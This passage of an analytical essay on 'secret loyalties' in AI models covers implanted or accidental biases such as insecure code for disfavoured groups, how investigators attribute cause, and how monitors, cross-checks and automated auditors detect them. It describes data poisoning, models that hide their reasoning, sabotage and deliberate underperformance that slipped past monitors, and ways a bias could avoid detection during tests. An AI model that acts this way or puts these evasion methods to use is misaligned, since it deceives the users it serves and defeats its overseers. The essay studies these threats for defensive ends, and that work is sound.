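| Legal mandate | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Accident | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 8% |

The result makes accident unlikely, but mandate is still six times as likely as implantation. The probability of implantation rises slightly, only because accident has become less likely. More tests of the same kind could rule out accident but never raise the probability of implantation above one in seven.

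She needs evidence that is more likely under one of the two remaining explanations than under the other. Suppose she finds that the model also rates the official above equally senior and famous Chinese colleagues, whom the law protects just as much. If the chance of this finding is 60 per cent under implantation, 5 per cent under mandate and 10 per cent under accident, the probabilities of the three explanations become 63, 31 and 6 per cent.

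The starting probabilities still matter. If she had begun with a 1 per cent chance of implantation and a 69 per cent chance of mandate, the same two findings would have raised the chance of implantation to only 13 per cent. Two careful people who accept the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether to accuse anyone.

### Evidence of the cause and who holds it

| Evidence | What would suggest implantation | Who holds it |
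|---|---|---|
| Matched principals | The model favours one party over others with equal fame and legal protection | Anyone who can question the model |
| Earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) | The slant appears suddenly after training on data with no clear purpose | The developer, unless it has published them |
| Training data and its change records | Someone added examples that serve one principal, outside the usual process | The developer, though regulators may be able to demand them |
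| Access logs | Someone made an unexplained change to the data, weights or prompt | The developer and any cloud company it uses |
| Reasoning traces | The model plans to help its principal, whereas a reference to rules would suggest a mandate | Anyone, for an open model that writes out its reasoning; otherwise mainly the developer |

Outsiders can usually collect only matched comparisons and, for some models, reasoning traces. Traces are less useful for crude loyalties because the model may act on a fixed habit without reasoning about it. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote that assisting Falun Gong "might be against policies", which suggests that compliance rules caused the refusals. CrowdStrike published no trace that explains the insecure code.

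Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, could help to identify a side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints and found that models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before broader misalignment appeared. If compliance training damaged R1's code in a similar way, DeepSeek might find that earlier versions already refused sensitive requests but still wrote secure code for the same groups. Outsiders can make a rougher comparison, because DeepSeek has published V3-Base, the model it trained R1 from. If V3-Base already writes worse code for Tibetans, R1's later training probably isn't the original cause.

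Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system", so investigators may depend on the developer's records. They recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, and auditable provenance records, which show what data a developer used and where it came from. *Secretly Loyal AIs* adds that more than one person should have to authorise critical updates. It argues that most of these measures need little new research, but would be moderately hard to build and would slow developers down.

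Provenance records have already helped in an experiment. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites a study in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. In a real case, the records would be most useful against an insider whose account had made the change. If an outsider had published a poisoned web page, investigators might be able to identify the page from the records but not its author. The records would help little if the developer's own managers had ordered the change and could alter them.

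Chinese regulators can demand some of this information. Under Article 19, providers must explain where their training data comes from and what tagging rules they give the people who label examples. Those rules could show what R1's labellers taught it about Falun Gong or Tibet. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a Chinese technical standard, also calls for a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain. Neither requirement helps foreign customers much, because regulators must keep commercial and state secrets confidential, and a government that had ordered a slant would have no reason to publish the evidence.

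### Catching an attacker only once

Banerjee argues that defenders have to catch a secret loyalty only once per principal. If they can reliably trace it to the attacker, the company can dismiss that person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other AI companies can refuse to employ them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence than it could after an accidental fault, which the next training run might produce again. Banerjee accepts that the argument is weaker for governments, which are hard to prosecute and can send someone else.

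His argument depends on identifying the attacker, but the person who benefits from a loyalty is not always the one who planted it. A model that favours a politician might be the work of the politician's staff, an admirer acting alone, or an opponent hoping to cause a scandal. Knowing who benefits gives investigators somewhere to start, but it doesn't justify punishing anyone.

Crude loyalties are particularly hard to trace to someone because they can pass for ordinary quirks. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that a preference for someone who appears often in the training data would be even less incriminating, and that if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidents.

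This affects deterrence, because attackers have little to fear if they expect the implant to be found but not traced to them. Suppose that planting the invented purchasing assistant's bias would earn the supplier a $2 million profit. Someone has a 50 per cent chance of finding the bias, and investigators then have a 10 per cent chance of proving who planted it, so the supplier faces a 5 per cent chance of punishment. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the profit. If better records raised the chance of proof to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $8 million would be enough.

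Catching each principal once is also less reassuring if any company that sells through AI recommendations might be tempted to plant a bias. A successful prosecution would deter some of the others only if they thought investigators could trace their attempts too.

### Whether harm and remedies depend on intent

Intent arguably matters less than this suggests. An organisation whose website has no working login suffers the same harm whether the cause was sabotage, censorship training or bad data. In each case, the immediate response is to stop relying on the model for that work, fix the code and test the alternatives. CrowdStrike advises companies to test AI agents thoroughly in the setting where they will use them, and this advice doesn't depend on its guess about the cause.

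The cause matters more for a lasting repair. If the fault is accidental, the developer may be able to train it away. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model on about 200 benign examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein often avoided it by stopping training earlier. Neither team tested these remedies on a bias against particular groups. If the law requires the slant, the developer may be unable to remove it from its domestic product, so foreign customers would have to retrain the model or choose another. If someone planted it, they may still have access and may have planted other behaviours, so the company has to check everything they could have changed.

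An accidental slant can also become deliberate. If a company discovers that its model favours the company's products and decides to leave it that way without telling anyone, it gets the same benefit as if it had planted the preference. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* predicts that a chief executive would be more likely to report an accidental loyalty than a planted one, but suggests that at least two heads of AI companies might side with the loyal model.

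Reporting rules tend to focus on harm or prohibited content rather than intent. Under Article 14 of the Chinese measures, providers that discover illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, whatever the cause. Insecure code for a Tibetan bank is not obviously illegal content, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would have to report it. The OECD entry on R1 attributes the reported harm to the system's "use and training" but includes no claim that anyone intended it. The European Union's AI Act likewise defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious damage to property. A bias that moved a few per cent of orders from one computer supplier to another would probably not meet that definition, even if the developer could prove that an employee had planted it.

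## Whether better monitors offset better covert agents

Developers don't need to know who planted a loyalty to try to catch a model acting on it. They already use AI models to monitor other models, so each new generation could supply better monitors as well as better covert agents. The risk might therefore stay roughly level. For crude loyalties it might even fall, because a fixed bias stays the same as monitors improve.

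However, monitors have to keep up with growing use of AI as well as with more skilled covert agents. Suppose a bias does $1 million of damage a month, and auditors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month. On average, the bias will last 20 months and do $20 million of damage. If use of the model doubles, and the monthly damage doubles with it, auditors must double their monthly chance of discovery to keep the average total at $20 million. In the survey of web developers, AI's estimated share of their code doubled between 2025 and 2026.

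### Why repetition can expose a model

The case for optimism is strongest when each harmful act has some chance of standing out. If a monitor flags each act with probability *p*, and the flags are independent of each other, its chance of flagging at least one of *n* acts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the monitor has a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging each act and the model acts 5,000 times, the chance that the monitor misses every act is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or 0.7 per cent. The chance of at least one flag is therefore 99.3 per cent.

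| Number of harmful acts | Chance of a flag if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a flag if *p* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

A model with a sophisticated covert loyalty could keep its risk of detection low by acting only ten times, when the stakes were highest. A crude loyalty does its harm through repetition, so it cannot be that selective. Even if an attacker makes each act ten times harder to spot, the monitor will probably still flag one after ten times as many acts.

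This calculation assumes that the monitor's chance of flagging each act is independent of the others. But it may miss thousands of similar acts for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of bias, and that if it can, it flags a tenth of the acts. The average chance per act is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one flag in 5,000 acts is only about 1 per cent.

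Staff also have to read the transcripts that a monitor flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50. A monitor with a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging each act would flag about five of the 5,000 acts. If staff chose flagged transcripts at random and read the same share of them, they would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of reading at least one of the five. They presumably read the most alarming ones first, which would help them find sabotage but not a recommendation for a reputable computer supplier.

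### When each act looks like ordinary work

The invented purchasing assistant makes 20,000 comparisons a year that include the favoured supplier, and recommends that supplier in 11,000 of them instead of 10,000. Suppose a monitor cannot tell biased recommendations from honest ones and flags 0.1 per cent of both. It will flag about 20 comparisons a year whether or not the assistant is biased. With the bias, about 11 of those flags fall on recommendations of the favoured supplier, instead of 10. The company will almost certainly see at least one flag, but a flag is no evidence of bias, because the monitor is just as likely to flag an honest recommendation as a biased one.

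A more capable monitor could get no more evidence from a single answer if biased and honest assistants differ only in how often they recommend the supplier. A biased assistant recommends it 55 per cent of the time and an honest one 50 per cent, so a recommendation is only 1.1 times as likely from the biased assistant as from the honest one. By Bayes' rule, an investigator who put the odds of a bias at 1 to 1,000 should raise them to 1.1 to 1,000 after seeing one recommendation.

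Many answers together are much stronger evidence than a single answer. If the assistant recommends the supplier in 1,100 of 2,000 evenly matched comparisons, the odds that it has this particular bias rise more than 20,000-fold, to about 22 to 1. A simple counting program could provide this evidence if somebody knew which supplier to count and collected the large samples needed to detect small biases.

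Better monitors of single outputs can offset biased code much more than biased advice, because a monitor can find a flaw in a single program. Even if attackers keep the flaw rate within the normal range, as in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, a monitor that found and fixed the flaws would prevent most of the harm. In the earlier worked example, the bias added 70 flawed components to the 200 the disfavoured group would have had anyway. A monitor that caught 90 per cent of all flaws would leave only seven of the extra 70. The company might still never suspect the model, because most of the flaws the monitor caught would be ordinary mistakes.

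All of this assumes an honest monitor, but an attacker may be able to compromise the monitor too.

### Monitors facing stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from defeating oversight, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Under the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

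From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's. The estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap | Role that gained more from general ability |
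|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

The Debate result is barely better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. In three of the four games, guards gained more from general ability, so they would do better if both sides improved equally. But the estimates suggest that this advantage is not enough when the monitor is much weaker than the model it oversees.

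Backdoor Code is the closest of these games to a coding model that plants flaws. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because they were better at writing faults that worked. Among faults that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape the Guard. This is some evidence that capability helps with sabotage more than with hiding it. However, the faults only had to pass automated tests, and people would often have found them obvious. Engels and colleagues also told the models to attack instead of training a loyalty into them.

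A fixed bias should give monitors a further advantage, because only the Guard's rating can rise. Under the Elo formula, a Guard that catches a fixed opponent 10 per cent of the time would catch it about 53 per cent of the time after gaining 400 points in that game. But in Backdoor Code, the Guards' ratings rose so slowly with general ability that gaining 400 points might require a far more capable model.

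Some monitors might not improve at all. In Engels and colleagues' model of performance, extra intelligence stops adding skill beyond a certain point, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A monitor that judges one purchasing recommendation at a time would probably reach that point quickly, since each recommendation contains little evidence.

### Automated auditors

Auditors have more room to improve than monitors of single outputs, because they can choose their questions and compare the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including the subtle preference for Russian interests. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

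When the auditor could only hold ordinary conversations, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5 per cent of investigations. That rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue. These rates are probably higher than an auditor would achieve in practice, because this one knew that each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses at what it was.

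In one behaviour that closely resembles a crude loyalty, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 investigations of two such models. An automated auditor can therefore sometimes discover whom a model favours without a list of suspects.

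The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers or a method that also penalised confessions. The auditor's average success rate across all its tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

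These models all started from the same Llama model, so the attackers' side improved without a more capable model. An attacker could similarly use better training to make a crude loyalty harder to find without making the model more intelligent. Auditors can also fail to benefit from advances in auditing. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered the basic version of the text-continuation tool, the auditor never used it.

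Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for examining a model's internals gave auditors only limited help. The tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On the other models, the tools made little difference or reduced success, partly because they can distract the auditor with false leads.

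Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. In another experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. The hidden behaviours differed, so comparing these results does not show how much access to weights or training data helps auditors.

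### Recognising tests and hiding reasoning

More capable models are also better at telling when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, with questions such as whether each conversation was an evaluation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones, with Anthropic's scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89.

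Small differences between models may not mean much, because the scores depended partly on which model had produced the real conversations. But small models seem to lack the ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and that a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the score.

Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test, not whether they would behave differently because of it. A crude loyalty responds to a name or topic, so it should appear in a test even if the model can recognise the test. However, an attacker could add a fixed exception for tests, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Even if the exception switched off the purchasing assistant's bias in only 80 per cent of test questions, the measured slant would shrink from five percentage points to one, and an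 auditor would need about 25 times as many answers to detect it. Even crude loyalties could therefore be harder to find in capable models.

Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, a longer technical document, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use that reasoning, according to The Stack.

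When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. These findings come largely from tests with such instructions, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned with its developers' intentions than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

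The drop in flags is hard to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitors may have caught less of its misbehaviour. A combination of both could produce the same drop as better behaviour alone.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

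Defenders looking for crude loyalties lose little when reasoning becomes less readable, because such a loyalty is closer to what *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* calls a reflex. They still lose some useful clues, such as Grok's visible searches for Musk's opinions.

### Checking one company's model against another's

Banerjee offers a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on more capable monitors. One attacker is unlikely to get inside every leading AI company, so different companies' models should rarely share a loyalty. A government could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have each check the others' work. If one had a secret loyalty, the other two should notice the discrepancy.

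This works well for a dramatic discrepancy, such as one model inserting a login that bypasses a program's security. It is harder to apply to a small bias, because honest models often disagree too. Suppose the purchasing assistant and an honest competitor repeatedly compare two equally good suppliers, and the competitor chooses each one half the time. If their choices are independent, they will disagree in half the comparisons, as two honest models would. An auditor who only counted disagreements would miss the bias. Checking which supplier the assistant chose in those disagreements does reveal it, since the assistant will choose the favoured one 55 per cent of the time.

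Companies can also reduce the harm without detecting the bias. If a buyer asks the assistant and two honest models and follows the majority, the favoured supplier wins 52.5 per cent of the time, so its advantage falls by half. The assistant decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. If they disagree in 20 per cent of comparisons, the advantage falls to one percentage point. A biased model therefore has less influence when the honest models are similar, although that similarity is dangerous when they share a mistake.

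The independence that Banerjee relies on has exceptions, in which one model is a poor check on another. Several companies might collect the same poisoned web pages. A slant might also spread through training data written by another company's model, as a pro-British slant did in the Phantom Transfer experiment. Models under the same censorship law may share a slant too.

Banerjee thinks one AI company will more likely than not pull far ahead of its competitors, leaving no equally capable model to check its model's work. This would be a serious problem for checking advanced research or complicated code. It would matter less for many crude biases, because an auditor can repeatedly ask both the leading model and a much weaker one to recommend a computer supplier, then compare how often each model recommends each supplier.

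Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Asking three models costs roughly three times as much as asking one if their prices are similar, and someone has to decide what to do when the answers differ. A ministry might accept this for a large tender, but a small firm choosing a printer probably won't. Auditors could instead compare a sample of answers from each model and publish the results, so every customer would benefit from one set of tests.

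### Whether installing a loyalty reveals how to detect it

Banerjee also argues that the procedure for installing a loyalty might give defenders a way to detect it. They could use the procedure on their own copy of a model, learn what traces it leaves, and look for those traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he thinks it is possible but not necessarily likely. He adds that attackers will often want to check whether the installation worked, so they need the loyalty to be detectable to some extent.

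The available experiments give the argument mixed support. In Phantom Transfer, the researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what to look for in the training data. Neither filtering the data with that judge nor having another model rewrite every example stopped the slant from spreading. Auditing the finished models partly succeeded, particularly when auditors questioned them directly. Knowing how the attack worked was therefore more useful for testing the model than for inspecting the data.

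AuditBench suggests that defenders also need to practise a procedure that suits how the model was trained. Investigations using the text-continuation tool identified the hidden behaviour 86.6 per cent of the time in models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The tool helped only modestly with models trained on conversations. A defender who practised on the document-trained models could become overconfident about finding loyalties in the conversation-trained ones. All these models also had narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that an attacker mixes into a model's main training.

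It is also much easier for an attacker to check that a covert loyalty works than for a defender to find it. The supplier behind the purchasing assistant's bias would only have to count how often the assistant recommended it in a few hundred comparisons. A defender would have to do the same for many suppliers and many kinds of product without knowing who the principal was, and Lamerton and Roger's audits almost always needed that information.

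*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a "tractable defensive foothold" because a secret loyalty has a specific principal, but this foothold helps less when almost any company could be the principal.

Banerjee also proposes monitoring the attackers' own conversations with AI. If they need an AI researcher's help to install a sophisticated loyalty, as he expects, they will have to explain the task in fairly plain language. A monitor of those messages would not need to understand a superhuman model. But a crude loyalty takes less help to plant, and an insider who adds a sentence to a system prompt may not need to consult an AI, leaving no conversation to monitor.

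### Old models and newer auditors

Old models give auditors their clearest chance to gain an advantage over attackers. People can keep using a downloaded open-weight model for years, and any bias in its weights will stay the same unless they retrain it. In 2028, an auditor could test a 2025 model with methods that the attacker could not have anticipated. Old models may also be worse at recognising tests, so a model trained to hide its bias during tests would do so less reliably.

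*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* provided a small example of this during 2026. It applied a newer method to seven of the AuditBench models, and the method worked on all of them. But the study had excluded six others because they did not show their hidden behaviour strongly enough, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect a slant of a few percentage points.

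Better methods help only if somebody uses them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight organisations achieve, which may fall short because they neglect it or decide it costs too much. An AI company has little commercial reason to audit a model it no longer sells. Customers who still use the model may lack the skill to audit it, or may assume that someone tested it properly at release. If the company has withdrawn the model without publishing its weights, outsiders can test it only if the company gives them access.

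Some of the harm will also be irreversible by the time better auditing is available. A firm that has used biased advice for two years cannot easily recover the contracts it awarded, and it can replace flawed software only after finding the flaws. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, companies and governments learn of the attack but cannot tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so they have to rewrite years of infrastructure.
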